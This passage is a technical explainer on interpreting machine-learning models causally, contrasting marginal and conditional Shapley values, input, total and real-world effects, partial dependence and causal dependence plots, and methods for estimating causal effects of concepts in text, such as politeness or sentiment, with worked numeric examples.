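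Conditional averaging is also difficult in practice because, with more than a few features, hardly any records match the known values exactly. The investigator has to estimate the conditional average with a second model, and any errors in that model carry over to the explanation. For their second model, Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict the original model's output from incomplete inputs.

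Marginal averaging isolates the effect of an input but has to leave the support of the data. Conditional averaging stays within the support but gives credit to features that the model doesn't use. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) argues that the choice should depend on the purpose of the explanation.

Chen and colleagues used survey data on 25,535 people to train a linear model that predicts deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. Marginal averaging gave body mass index no credit, while conditional averaging gave it some because it is correlated with the other features. Including it in the conditional analysis also reduced the credit for those features, so a conditional explanation depends on which unused features the analyst includes. Such an explanation can still be useful, for instance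 to show that a model relies on stand-ins for a sensitive feature that its developers deliberately left out.

Chen and colleagues recommend marginal averaging for people refused a loan, because these applicants want to know what would change the lender's decision. They trained a model to predict whether borrowers would default, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and replaced up to ten of them with their average values, one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This result was close to guaranteed because the model was a logistic regression, which is linear in the log odds of default. In such a model, a feature's marginal Shapley value is exactly how much the log odds change when we set that feature to its average.

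Their example for conditional averaging is a search for genes that affect how a cancer responds to a drug. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso regression, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Conditional averaging recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal averaging, because it shared credit with genes that the regression had dropped. But marginal averaging worked about as well when they fitted an elastic net instead, which spreads its coefficients over correlated genes. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while the preparatory calculations for conditional averaging took six hours. If the aim is to learn about the data, it may be easier to change the model than the method of explanation.

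Researchers still disagree, even about which version is the norm. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) describes marginal averaging as dominant, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which appeared the same month, says conditional averaging has become standard. The first description seems closer to everyday practice. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) reports that practitioners mainly use the marginal version, which is much easier to estimate and built into the most popular SHAP software.

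*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) develops confidence intervals for the conditional version, after years in which researchers focused almost entirely on point estimates. Unconditional versions may be easier to understand, however. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts gave the highest clarity rating to a variant that draws each unknown feature independently, which creates even more unrealistic inputs than ordinary marginal averaging.

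### Changing correlated features together

Some questions don't require this choice. If we treat x₁ and x₂ as a single feature and set both to 0 or both to 1, we use only inputs that occur. The effect on the output is 1 in both f and g. Hooker and Mentch similarly suggest removing or shuffling correlated features together and then retraining the model. Chen and colleagues hope researchers will find ways to rewrite models in terms of independent underlying factors, for which marginal and conditional averaging would agree.

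In the Parkinson's network, we could multiply RAP and DDP by the same factor and adjust any other measurements that depend on them. This would show how the predicted severity responds to a more irregular voice, but not which of the two inputs causes the change.

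## Effects in the model and effects in the world

Suppose a patient with Parkinson's disease takes voice lessons and learns to speak more steadily. RAP and DDP both fall, so the network predicts milder disease, although the disease is as severe as before. Lowering the RAP input alone would change the prediction by a different amount. "The effect of RAP" can therefore mean at least three things, and people often confuse them when explaining models.

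### Three effects and the graphs they require

The input effect is the change in the prediction Ŷ when we change one number going into the model and leave the other inputs alone. The total effect on Ŷ is the change in the prediction when the real variable changes, along with every input that depends on it. The effect on Y is the change in the real outcome when the real variable changes. With X₁ for the input and X̃₁ for the real variable, as before, we get each effect by comparing two values of x₁ in

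input effect: E[Ŷ | do(X₁ = x₁)]

total effect on Ŷ: E[Ŷ | do(X̃₁ = x₁)]

effect on Y: E[Y | do(X̃₁ = x₁)]

Computing the input effect requires only the computation graph. Computing the total effect on Ŷ also requires a causal graph of the features, because we have to work out which other inputs would change and by how much. That graph doesn't need to include Y. Estimating the effect on Y requires the data-generating graph with Y in it, and the model is only a possible tool for estimating it. Zhao (2024), in *Causal Perspectives on "Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables…"*, describes studying the first of these effects as "explaining a machine" and the last as "explaining the real world".

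### A linear example

A company wants to predict how well job applicants will perform. It has records of their training X₁ and their skill X₂, but not of their motivation U, which is independent of training. Skill and performance Y follow two equations:

X₂ = X₁ + U

Y = X₂ + U

Motivation is the difference between skill and training, so Y = X₂ + (X₂ − X₁). The best predictor is therefore f = 2x₂ − x₁, which makes no errors. A one-unit rise in each feature has the following effects.

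| | Input effect | Total effect on Ŷ | Effect on Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, X₁ | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Skill, X₂ | +2 | +2 | +1 |

An applicant with 3 units of training and 1 of motivation has a skill of 4 and a performance of 5, and the prediction is 2 × 4 − 3 = 5.

If we change only the training field, from 3 to 4, the prediction falls to 4. More training lowers the prediction because, among equally skilled people, those who needed more training are less motivated. But if the applicant really does another unit of training, their skill rises to 5. The prediction becomes 2 × 5 − 4 = 6, and their performance also rises to 6. Training has no direct effect on performance, so all the gain comes through skill.

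If we change only the skill field, from 4 to 5, the prediction rises to 7. The same happens if the applicant's real skill rises for some reason other than training or motivation, because skill doesn't affect the training field. But their performance rises only to 6. In the records, an extra unit of skill at a given level of training always comes with an extra unit of motivation, which adds a second unit to performance. An intervention on skill doesn't raise motivation, so a model that had been perfectly accurate now predicts one unit too much.

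Lack of data or accuracy doesn't explain these discrepancies. If training and motivation are normally distributed, every combination of training and skill can occur, and f is exactly E[Y | X₁, X₂]. The model's output also has no hidden confounders given its inputs. But motivation confounds skill and performance in the data-generating graph, and the proof about Ŷ doesn't apply to that graph.

Recording motivation would remove the confounding but violate positivity, since training and motivation together determine skill. The formulas 2x₂ − x₁, x₂ + u and x₁ + 2u would all fit the records perfectly. If skill also varied for other reasons, a regression on all three features would recover x₂ + u. The fitted model's input effects would be 0 for training and +1 for skill, which are their direct effects on performance.

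### Partial dependence and the back-door criterion

Partial dependence averages the model's output with one input held fixed. In the job example, its slope is −1 for training and +2 for skill. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, observed that its formula is the adjustment formula with the model f in place of the conditional mean of Y. Partial dependence therefore gives the effect on Y if f estimates E[Y | X] well and the other features satisfy the back-door criterion. Zhao's later account also requires consistency and positivity.

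In the job example, the criterion fails for both features. The only other feature available when we study training is skill, which is an effect of training. Leaving skill out solves this problem, since a regression of performance on training alone has a slope of +1. When we study skill, adjusting for training leaves open the path through motivation, and no recorded variable can block it. (An analyst who knew the graph and that the equations were linear could still find the effect of skill on performance by dividing the effect of training on performance by its effect on skill, which gives 1/1 = 1.)

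Zhao and Hastie use partial dependence to study how air pollution affects Boston house prices. They assume that pollution doesn't affect the other recorded features and that those features block every back-door path. In three kinds of model, prices barely change with the concentration of nitrogen oxides until it reaches about 0.67 parts per ten million, and then prices drop. Zhao and Hastie leave open whether pollution causes the drop or some confounding remains.

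Zhao and Hastie also look at distance from the city's employment centres. Houses further out cost more on average, and they treat this as the total effect of distance because location is unlikely to be an effect of the other features. But in a random forest, increasing the distance with the other features fixed lowers the predicted price, mainly for houses very close to the centre. They conclude that if two districts are otherwise alike, people will pay more to live in the more central one.

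This conclusion needs another assumption. In the job example, training also has a positive total effect and a negative partial dependence, but its direct effect on performance is zero. The reversal in Boston could arise in the same way. Suppose crime is lower further out, and a district's unrecorded appeal both reduces crime and raises prices. Among districts with equal crime, the more distant ones would then tend to be less appealing, and therefore cheaper, even if nobody cared about distance itself.

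Partial dependence can also differ between models of the same data. When Zhao and Hastie estimated how a car's acceleration affects its fuel economy, the direction of the trend depended on the algorithm. Each curve correctly describes its own model, but the curves can't all be right about the effect in real cars. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports that such disagreements are common, even between models that make equivalent predictions. In a test with identical training data, explanations agreed perfectly between models of the same type but often differed between types, such as trees and linear models.

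The back-door criterion has to hold separately for each feature we want to study. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Linking a predictive model to causal effect estimation*, give a condition that covers all of them: the features must include every direct cause of Y and nothing that Y affects. An accurate model's response to a change in one feature is then the effect on Y of changing that feature while holding the others fixed. Investigators can estimate this effect without knowing how the features influence one another, but its interpretation depends on those influences. If the other features are causes of the one being changed, the estimate is the effect within a subgroup that shares the same values of those other features. If some are consequences of it, the estimate leaves out any effect through them. The job records fail the condition because they omit motivation, which is a direct cause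 of performance.

### When a non-zero input effect marks a direct cause

Sometimes we only want to know which features are direct causes of Y. In *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) ask when a non-zero average input effect identifies a feature as a direct cause. To calculate this effect for a yes-or-no feature, they change its value from 0 to 1 in every record, keep the other inputs fixed, and average the change in the predicted probability of Y.

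Their first theorem mainly assumes faithfulness and a model that reproduces P(Y | X) exactly. Faithfulness means that the data come from a loop-free causal graph and that every independence in the data follows from that graph. The theorem states that if there are also no unobserved variables and no feature is an effect of Y, a feature has a non-zero average input effect if and only if it is a direct cause of Y.

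Once we know all the direct causes of Y, no other feature in such a dataset helps to predict it, so an accurate model's output doesn't depend on the other features. For example, ice cream sales help to predict drownings if the records omit the weather. If the records include the weather, and the weather accounts for the whole association, ice cream sales have no effect on an accurate model's predictions.

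The converse can fail because effects can cancel. A drug might raise the chance of recovery by 30 percentage points in half of all patients and lower it by 30 points in the other half. Its average input effect would be zero even though it directly affects recovery. Faithfulness doesn't rule this out. If doctors treat one half more often than the other, the drug and recovery can still be associated, both overall and within each half. Because the average may include combinations of features that never occur, the theorem also needs positivity, which neither assumption includes.

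Cheng and colleagues then allow for hidden direct causes of Y. They treat a feature as an acceptable substitute for a hidden cause if it directly affects that cause (an "activator") or is a direct effect of it (a "proxy"). Under the same two assumptions, if every hidden direct cause has an activator or proxy among the features and no feature is an effect of Y, then direct causes, activators and proxies all have non-zero input effects. Other features can have them too, in three cases:

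- The feature is a direct cause of a proxy.
- The feature shares a hidden cause with a proxy.
- An "inducing path" connects the feature to Y. Every other recorded variable on such a path is a collider that also affects Y, directly or indirectly. (A relaxed version drops this last requirement for the variable next to Y.)

A feature that is a false positive only for one of the first two reasons is independent of Y, so a simple independence test can remove it. The test can't remove false positives due to inducing paths.

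In the job example, skill is both a direct cause of performance and a proxy for motivation, so training is a direct cause of a proxy. An inducing path also runs from training through skill and motivation to performance. The independence test doesn't remove training, because training affects performance through skill. If training and motivation vary equally, the correlation between training and performance is 0.45.

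The theorems also don't cover the size or sign of an effect. For example, training has an input effect of −1 but a real effect of +1. Counting proxies as correct findings is another weakness for anyone who plans to act on the results. If the weather is unrecorded, ice cream sales count as a correct finding because they are a proxy for the weather, which is a cause of drownings, but banning ice cream would not prevent any drownings.

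Cheng and colleagues exclude "standalone" hidden causes, which have no activator or proxy among the features. Taken literally, this would rule out almost every real dataset, but the exclusion looks stricter than necessary. A hidden cause that is independent of all the features adds noise to Y without creating an association between Y and any feature. In a randomised drug trial, for example, recovery depends on many unrecorded things, but they don't bias the estimated effect of the drug.

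To test the theorems, Cheng and colleagues generated data from random causal graphs with 40 to 80 variables, trained logistic regressions and random forests on sets of 10,000 records, and compared the features with non-zero effects to the true direct causes. Without hidden variables, agreement was typically in the mid-to-high 90% range. With two to six hidden variables, none of them standalone, it ranged from 84% to 99%. Standalone causes reduced it further. In the logistic regressions with 40 variables, agreement was 83% with two standalone causes and 70% with six, while the models' accuracy fell from 79% to 65%. The added noise may explain much of this decline, since it makes weak effects harder to learn.

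These scores are weaker evidence than they seem. The paper's formula divides the size of the union of the two sets of features by the number of true direct causes, which can never give less than 100%. The scores presumably use the intersection instead, which would make them the share of true direct causes that the method found. False positives don't lower that share. Cheng and colleagues also counted inducing paths in their random graphs and found few, but real causal graphs may differ.

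Another experiment used simulated car-insurance claims, in which the direct causes of a claim's cost were the damage to the car, the car's value and whether it was stolen. A logistic regression and a random forest were both 98.6% accurate. In the logistic regression, the six inputs with the largest average effects all described damage or theft. In the random forest, inputs describing the accident's severity ranked fourth and fifth, although severity is not a direct cause. Cheng and colleagues suggest that experts who know some of the direct causes could use such rankings to choose between equally accurate models.

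### Causal dependence plots

Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2023), in *Causal Dependence Plots*, show how to calculate the total effect on Ŷ. They combine the predictive model with a causal model of its features, which the investigator has to supply or learn from data. In their main example, parental income P affects the funding of a child's school F, and both affect the child's starting salary S:

F = 2P³ + noise

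S = F − P² + noise

If a record has P = 0.5 and F = 0.35, the equation for F gives 0.25 without noise, so the noise is 0.10. To find the total effect of raising P to 1, we keep this noise and recalculate F as 2 + 0.10 = 2.10, then run the predictive model on (1, 2.10). Repeating this for many values of P gives a curve for the record, and averaging the curves of all the records gives the total dependence plot. The partial dependence plot is made the same way, except that each record's F stays at its original value, so here we would run the model on (1, 0.35).

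The two plots can slope in opposite directions. If the predictive model learned the equation for S exactly, raising P from 0.5 to 1 would change the prediction by −0.75 with F fixed, and by +1 with F allowed to change in response. The random forest that Loftus and colleagues trained did not learn the equation exactly. With F fixed, its predictions rose with parental income, while true salaries fell.

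The total effect can also avoid some of the unrealistic inputs that make partial dependence hard to interpret. The noise in F has a standard deviation of 0.2, so at P = 1 a funding level of 2.10 is ordinary, while 0.35 is about eight standard deviations too low. This advantage disappears when we intervene on funding itself, because cutting a rich area's school funding to 0.35 would create that unusual combination in the real world, and the model may have no basis for predicting the consequences.

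Loftus and colleagues prove that partial dependence plots show natural direct effects, which they define by holding the other features at their recorded values. The usual definition holds them at the values they would have under the baseline treatment. Accumulated local effects are an alternative to partial dependence that averages the effect of each small change in an input over records near that value. Zhao finds that these effects match the usual definition if nothing confounds the input with the other features. The two kinds of plot agree when the model is a sum of separate contributions from each input.

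The main difficulty is getting the causal model of the features right, because several may fit the data. In an example from Zhao, X₁ and X₂ are independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the model's output is X₂. If X₁ has no influence on X₂, changing X₁ doesn't affect the output. But if X₂ equals X₁ multiplied by a third random sign, changing X₁ reverses the output for every unit, even though the data would look the same. The average effect is zero in both cases, so only the curves for individual units would differ.

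Loftus and colleagues suggest plotting the results for every causal model that seems plausible. In the salary example, they show the range between a model in which parental income affects school funding and one in which it doesn't. When they used an algorithm to learn a graph of tumour measurements, the algorithm could not determine the direction of the arrow between cell size and cell shape, so they checked both.

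### Causal and do-Shapley values

Shapley values can also take the causal relations between features into account. They depend on v(S), the expected output when we know only the features in S. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, define it by setting the real variables in S to their values and letting the other features respond:

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X̃_S = x_S)]

Janzing and colleagues intervene on the model's inputs, which amounts to averaging over the marginal distribution of the inputs that aren't held fixed. Heskes and colleagues deliberately don't separate the inputs from the real variables, because under marginal averaging a root cause, such as a gene, gets no credit for effects that act through other features.

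One of their examples is a model that predicts bicycle rentals from the temperature alone. Marginal averaging gives the same explanation for a 13-degree day in autumn as for one in winter. With causal Shapley values, the season also gets credit because it affects the temperature, so the explanation reflects that 13 degrees is warm for winter. If the model instead predicts hotel bookings from the season alone, the temperature gets no credit, since changing the temperature doesn't change the season. Conditional averaging splits the credit in both examples, because it uses only the correlation between season and temperature.

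In the job example, an applicant who is one unit above average in both training and skill has average motivation. If we measure everything from its average, the prediction and the performance for this applicant are both 1.

| | v({1}) | v({2}) | v({1, 2}) | Credit for training | Credit for skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal, for Ŷ | −1 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Causal, for Ŷ | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
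| Causal, for Y | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ | ½ |

The causal credit of 0 for training is the average of two opposite effects. If we set training first, skill rises too, and the prediction goes up by 1. If we set skill first, adding training lowers the prediction by 1. Heskes and colleagues therefore recommend splitting each credit into a direct and an indirect part, which for training are −1 and +1. Without this split, a reader might conclude that training doesn't affect the model's prediction.

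Frye, Rowat and Feige (2020), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, instead use only the orders in which causes come before their effects, and average conditionally. This gives training a credit of 1 and skill a credit of 0. The paper applies the method to a network that predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000, placing age, sex, race and native country before features such as occupation and marital status. Sex had a small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because sex helps predict many of the later features. The method needs only a rough causal ordering. But Heskes and colleagues point out that it can give credit to a feature that merely shares a hidden cause with another, and that adding an arrow of zero strength to the graph can change the results.

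The do-Shapley values in the last row of the table explain the outcome instead of the prediction. Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022) developed them in *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions* for outcomes that nobody can generate at will, such as whether a customer stays with a company. They replace f(X) with Y in the formula for v(S) and prove that the resulting credits are the only ones with four properties. One is that a variable with no causal influence on the outcome gets no credit, which conditional Shapley values don't guarantee.

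For a model's output, we can run f on any input, but we still need the graph of the features. For a real outcome, we also need v(S) to be identifiable from the records. Jung and colleagues prove that v(S) is identifiable if no chain of hidden common causes connects any variable to one of its direct effects. The job records don't meet this condition, because motivation affects both skill and performance.

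The calculation can also be slow. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) notes that it may require a separate causal query for every subset of the features, which means over a million queries for 20 features, and proposes a faster method. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) reduces the work by grouping subsets that are equivalent given the graph. In the job example, once we set skill, also setting training doesn't change performance, so {2} and {1, 2} have the same value. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* leaves the effect of a wrong graph to future research, although an error in the graph could matter more than any approximation in the calculation.

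### Whether input effects are causal

Some researchers reserve the word "causal" for effects on Y. In *From What Ifs to Insights* (2025), Shmueli, Martens and colleagues compare causal inference with explanations such as "had your résumé included Python, the model would have invited you to an interview". They classify the relationship in these explanations as correlation, because the model learned it from associations in its training data. Cheng and colleagues likewise call the input effect "inherently association-based".

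Li, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory causal effects for model agnostic explanations*, treat the classifier itself as the system under study, with its inputs as potential causes and its prediction as the outcome. Five of these six researchers also worked on the paper with Cheng two years later, so the difference between the papers hardly reflects a dispute between research groups. Shmueli and colleagues themselves write that an explanation describes what causes the model to make a prediction.

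Li, Tran and colleagues are right about Ŷ, because we can change a model's input and watch its output change. Calling the result a correlation would also hide the difference between association and effect within the model. In the lender's records without homeownership, a degree was associated with 3.5 extra points, but its effect on the score was 2. The critics are right that a number that measures an effect on Ŷ may measure only an association with Y. In the job records, −1 is the association between training and performance among equally skilled people, not the effect of training on anyone's performance.

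*Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that most attributions are causal only under assumptions about the data-generating process, which authors rarely state. The total effect on Ŷ and the effect on Y require such assumptions, but the input effect does not. Explanations that specify both the intervention and the outcome avoid most of the confusion.

### Auditing, recourse and scientific discovery

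An auditor who asks whether a model uses a protected attribute, such as ethnicity, needs to know the input effect. But a model without an input for ethnicity can still treat ethnic groups differently. In *Decomposition of Global Feature Importance into Direct and Associative Components (DEDACT)*, König, Freiesleben and colleagues (2021) give the example of a model that uses postcodes, which are associated with ethnicity. Their method measures how much information about ethnicity reaches the prediction through each input. It doesn't need a causal graph, because any association can carry this information.

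Some audits require causal knowledge because they must separate acceptable paths from unacceptable ones. In an example from Frye, Rowat and Feige, men and women apply to different university departments, some of which are more competitive than others. An auditor who regards the choice of department as a fair influence on admissions needs to determine whether gender still affects the prediction once the department is known.

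Input effects can also show that a model would be dangerous to use. Zhao and Hastie describe a model trained on records of pneumonia patients that predicted a lower risk of death for those with asthma. Hospitals had sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, where they received better treatment. The input effect of asthma described the model correctly, and it was a reason not to use the model to decide who could safely go home. Making that decision well requires knowing how withholding intensive care affects Y.

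People seeking recourse, the reversal of a decision, usually need to know the total effect on Ŷ. The decision depends on the prediction, but applicants change their real circumstances, and other inputs may change as a result. In the job example, an applicant who left a unit of training off the form would gain a point (the input effect), but one who skipped the training would lose a point (the total effect). Chen and colleagues' advice to use marginal averaging for rejected loan applicants is therefore safe only when the recommended change doesn't affect the other inputs.

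Recourse can also improve the prediction more than the outcome. An extra unit of skill raises the prediction by 2 and performance by 1, and the voice lessons changed only the prediction. Shmueli and colleagues warn about recommendations that have no causal effect in the world. A lender that wants its advice to help people repay their loans, not just qualify for them, also has to consider the effect on Y.

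Scientific questions are usually about the effect on Y. Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, argue that scientists want to explain nature and not a particular predictive model. They therefore trained a network on simulated datasets whose true effects were known. Given a table of observational data, the network estimates how the mean of Y would change if an intervention moved each feature from one standard deviation below its average to one above. In one demonstration, it correctly estimated almost no effect for a feature that was a consequence of Y, although SHAP ranked that feature as important. On new simulated data from linear systems, its estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the true effects, compared with 0.62 for estimates based on each feature's correlation with Y. With hidden confounders, these correlations were 0.74 and 0.60.

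No amount of training removes the identification problem. Flaxman and colleagues show that when several causal models fit the data equally well, their method can at best average the effects those models imply, weighted by how common each model was in training. The job records, for example, also fit a world with no hidden motivation, in which job training directly lowers performance and Y = 2X₂ − X₁ is the true causal equation. An extra unit of skill would then raise performance by 2 instead of 1. If these were the only two possibilities, the estimate would fall between 1 and 2, and the simulated training data, not the company's records, would determine where.

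## When the cause is a concept in a text or image

Developers often train chatbots using a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. They may want to know whether it scores cheerful answers higher. Unlike the lender's model, which had an input for degrees, a reward model has no input for cheerfulness, because its inputs are words and cheerfulness is a property of many words together.

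Adjusting for the whole text removes all confounding, because the text determines the score. But the text also determines whether the answer is cheerful, so the propensity score is always 0 or 1 and positivity fails for every text. Without this adjustment, the estimate may be confounded, because cheerful answers may also be longer, cover different topics or contain fewer typos.

Suppose a reward model for film reviews adds 1 point if a review is positive and subtracts 2 points if it has typos. Typos occur in 20% of the positive reviews and 60% of the negative ones. The average score is 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6 for positive reviews and −2 × 0.6 = −1.2 for negative ones. The difference is 1.8 points, although positive sentiment adds only 1 point.

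Researchers have tried to get around this either by adjusting for only part of the text or by editing the text and rerunning the model.

### Adjusting for part of the text

In *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, Gui and Veitch (2022) ask whether a polite email gets a faster reply. Because the reply depends on a person, an investigator with old emails can't repeat the exchange with different wording. The data consist of the text X, its tone T (1 for polite, 0 for rude) and the outcome Y. They assume that readers always recognise the tone the writer intended, and that the text contains every common cause of tone and outcome.

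They imagine dividing the text into three parts. One depends only on the writer's tone, such as a closing "thank you for your help". Another depends only on other properties, such as the topic. The third depends on both, such as the way the writer describes a particular mistake. The last two parts, which we can together call V, contain all the confounding. The estimand, a version of what Pearl calls a controlled direct effect, holds V fixed:

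CDE = E[ E[Y | V, do(T = 1)] − E[Y | V, do(T = 0)] | T = 1 ]

The outer average covers the polite emails. It compares their expected outcome with the outcome expected if their tone were rude and V stayed the same. This comparison excludes any effect of politeness that goes through the third part of the text.

V can leave the tone open even though X doesn't. Knowing that an email is about a stolen card, for example, doesn't reveal whether it ends with a thank you. But nobody knows which words belong to V, so Gui and Veitch work with the expected outcome, Q(t, X) = E[Y | T = t, X]. In their causal graph, the first part of the text affects the outcome only through the tone that the reader perceives. Once we fix t, Q(t, X) therefore depends only on V. Instead of adjusting for the text, they adjust for two numbers:

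η(X) = (Q(0, X), Q(1, X))

The following invented example has 1,000 emails to a bank.

| Topic | Polite emails answered on time | Rude emails answered on time | η(X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 50% of 400 | 30% of 100 | (0.3, 0.5) |
| Billing | 90% of 100 | 70% of 400 | (0.7, 0.9) |

The bank answers 58% of the polite emails and 62% of the rude ones on time, so politeness seems to slightly reduce the chance of a timely answer. Given the exact wording of an email, the probability that it is polite is either 0% or 100%. Given only that η(X) = (0.3, 0.5), the probability that it is polite is 80%, and given (0.7, 0.9) it is 20%. We can therefore compare polite and rude emails that have the same η(X), and among these, politeness raises the chance of a timely answer by 20 percentage points.

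Adjusting for η(X) is sufficient because emails with the same pair of numbers have the same expected outcome under each tone. η(X) also satisfies positivity whenever V does, because the propensity score given η(X) is an average of propensity scores given V, and an average of numbers strictly between 0 and 1 is also strictly between 0 and 1.

The method therefore still needs positivity for V. The data also never contain a rude email with the same words as a polite one. To predict the outcome a polite email would have had if it were rude, Gui and Veitch apply a model trained on rude emails to the polite text. The prediction is right only if polite phrases that were rare or absent in the model's training data don't affect it. This is the same kind of extrapolation that made permutation importance unreliable.

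### How well the adjustment works

Gui and Veitch use DistilBERT, a small language model, with one output for Q(0, X) and another for Q(1, X). A third output predicts the tone, which discourages the network from discarding information about confounders. They then estimate the propensity score g from the two predicted outcomes and combine everything in one formula:

(1/n₁) × [ Σ_polite (Y − Q̂(0, X)) − Σ_rude (Y − Q̂(0, X)) × ĝ/(1 − ĝ) ]

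Here n₁ is the number of polite emails. The first sum compares each polite email's outcome with its predicted outcome if rude. The second corrects the first using the prediction errors on rude emails. Suppose the network predicts 0.2 instead of 0.3 for rude emails about fraud. The 400 polite fraud emails then contribute 400 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 120 to the first sum, which is 40 too much. The 100 rude fraud emails contribute 100 × (0.3 − 0.2) × 0.8/0.2 = 40 to the second, and subtracting this removes the error.

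To test the method, Gui and Veitch used 10,685 Amazon reviews of music products. The treatment was a five-star rating rather than one or two stars. They simulated an outcome that depended on the rating and on whether the product was a CD, which made the product type a confounder. They set the true effect to 0 or 1 and varied the noise and the strength of confounding, which gave eight settings.

| | No adjustment | Predicted outcomes only | Full method |
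|---|---|---|---|
| Average bias | 1.07 to 2.15 | 0.08 to 0.56 | 0.002 to 0.11 |
| How often the 95% interval contained the true effect | not reported | 0% to 2% | 57% to 87% |

The middle column shows the uncorrected estimate, which is the average of Q̂(1, X) − Q̂(0, X) over the treated texts. The full method had less bias in seven of the eight settings. Its confidence intervals were far better than the alternative's but still too narrow. Gui and Veitch attribute this to errors in the predicted outcomes, because coverage was close to 95% in the half of the simulated datasets with the most accurate predictions.

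The method for estimating the propensity score also mattered a lot. The paper's theorem requires only that the estimate improve with sample size as fast as a nearest-neighbour estimate does. But when Gui and Veitch used nearest neighbours, the intervals contained the true effect at most 39% of the time, and in two settings they never contained it.

They also analysed real complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Without adjustment, polite complaints were 3.8 percentage points less likely to get a response within 15 days. With the full method, they were 20.0 points more likely (95% interval 17.1 to 22.9). Gui and Veitch note that this fits intuition. The simpler method gave a similar estimate of 19.5 points, but the agreement is weak support because both methods use the same predicted outcomes.

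Imai and Nakamura (2024), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, found a case where Gui and Veitch's method fails. They used an earlier survey in which voters rated biographies of congressional candidates from 0 to 100, and estimated the effect of a military background, which appeared in 7% of the 5,291 ratings they analysed. The method gave an estimate of 45.7 points, with an interval from 33.7 to 57.7, which is hard to believe for one detail in a biography. All 5,291 estimated propensity scores were below 0.01 or above 0.99.

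Imai and Nakamura attribute the problem to the third output, because training a network to predict the treatment makes it keep the information that the adjustment should leave out. In their own method, a language model repeats each biography, and they take the activations from which it produces the text. A second network learns a summary of those activations by predicting only the outcome, and they then estimate the propensity score from that summary. This gave an estimate of 4.9 points, with an interval from 1.9 to 8.6. The true effect is unknown, but this estimate is at least plausible.

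Their method also needs the treatment and the confounders to be separable, meaning that neither determines the other. In simulations where the treatment and a confounder were two topics that shared many of their typical words, every method, including theirs, did badly.

The third output protects unconfoundedness but weakens positivity, and removing it does the opposite. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) describes the same trade-off as one between fidelity (how much of the remaining text the adjustment captures) and overlap. The paper uses a sensitivity analysis to measure how far off an estimate could be because of text the adjustment left out.

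Positivity can also appear to fail when the treatment isn't in the text. In *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation*, Zhang and Cai (2025) consider doctors' and nurses' notes as a record of confounders, with intravenous fluids as the treatment. In their simulation, the treatment depended on a single hidden factor, and positivity held given that factor. But as they adjusted for more word-like features, a growing share of patients had estimated propensity scores below 0.03 or above 0.97. In such cases, discarding irrelevant words can restore overlap without bringing back confounding. When the treatment is the tone of the text, the words that reveal it may also reflect confounders, so choosing what to discard is harder.

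### Editing the input and running the model again

If the outcome is a model's output, an investigator can change the concept and see what the model does. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, defined the effect of a concept C on an image classifier f this way:

CaCE = E[f(image) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(image) | do(C = 0)]

In one test by Goyal and colleagues, a classifier had to label images of a single bar as horizontal or vertical. In the training data, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. When they recoloured a bar without changing anything else, the classifier's output stayed the same, so the effect of colour was zero. TCAV, a popular method that looks for a direction in the network's activations that corresponds to a concept, still gave colour the highest possible score, 1.0, probably because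 it had picked up the correlation between colour and orientation.

Most images are harder to edit, so Goyal and colleagues trained a second network to generate pairs of images that differ in one concept. They warn that such a network can learn the confounding too, for example by adding cars when it generates bicycles.

Later work moved to text. CausaLM (2021) estimated a concept's effect by training classifiers to "forget" it. CEBaB (2022) is a collection of restaurant reviews that people rewrote to change one aspect, such as the opinion of the food or the ambience. Researchers could run a classifier on both versions and check whether an explanation method predicted the difference in output. Many popular methods did no better than comparing each review with a similar one.

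Paying people to rewrite reviews is expensive. Language models can now rewrite them cheaply, but they tend to change more than the instruction asks for, which can bias the estimate.

### Why RATE rewrites twice

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to rewrite texts and found that it corrected typos almost every time, whatever else they asked it to change. Comparing each original film review with its rewrite would therefore mix the effect of sentiment with the effect of removing typos.

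For a positive review x, let x′ be its negative rewrite and x″ the result of rewriting x′ to be positive again. RATE compares x′ with x″, not with x. Both x′ and x″ have been through the rewriter, so neither has typos. For a negative review, the first rewrite is positive and the second is negative. If r is the reward, the estimated effects are as follows.

| | Positive reviews | Negative reviews | All reviews |
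|---|---|---|---|
| Original against rewrite | 0.6 − 0 = 0.6 | 1 − (−1.2) = 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Rewrite against rewrite of the rewrite | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 |

Estimating the effect from a single rewrite gives too low a value for positive reviews and too high a value for negative ones, because the rewrite removes typos as well as changing the sentiment. If typos were equally common in both groups, the two errors would cancel in the overall average, but the estimate for each group would still be wrong.

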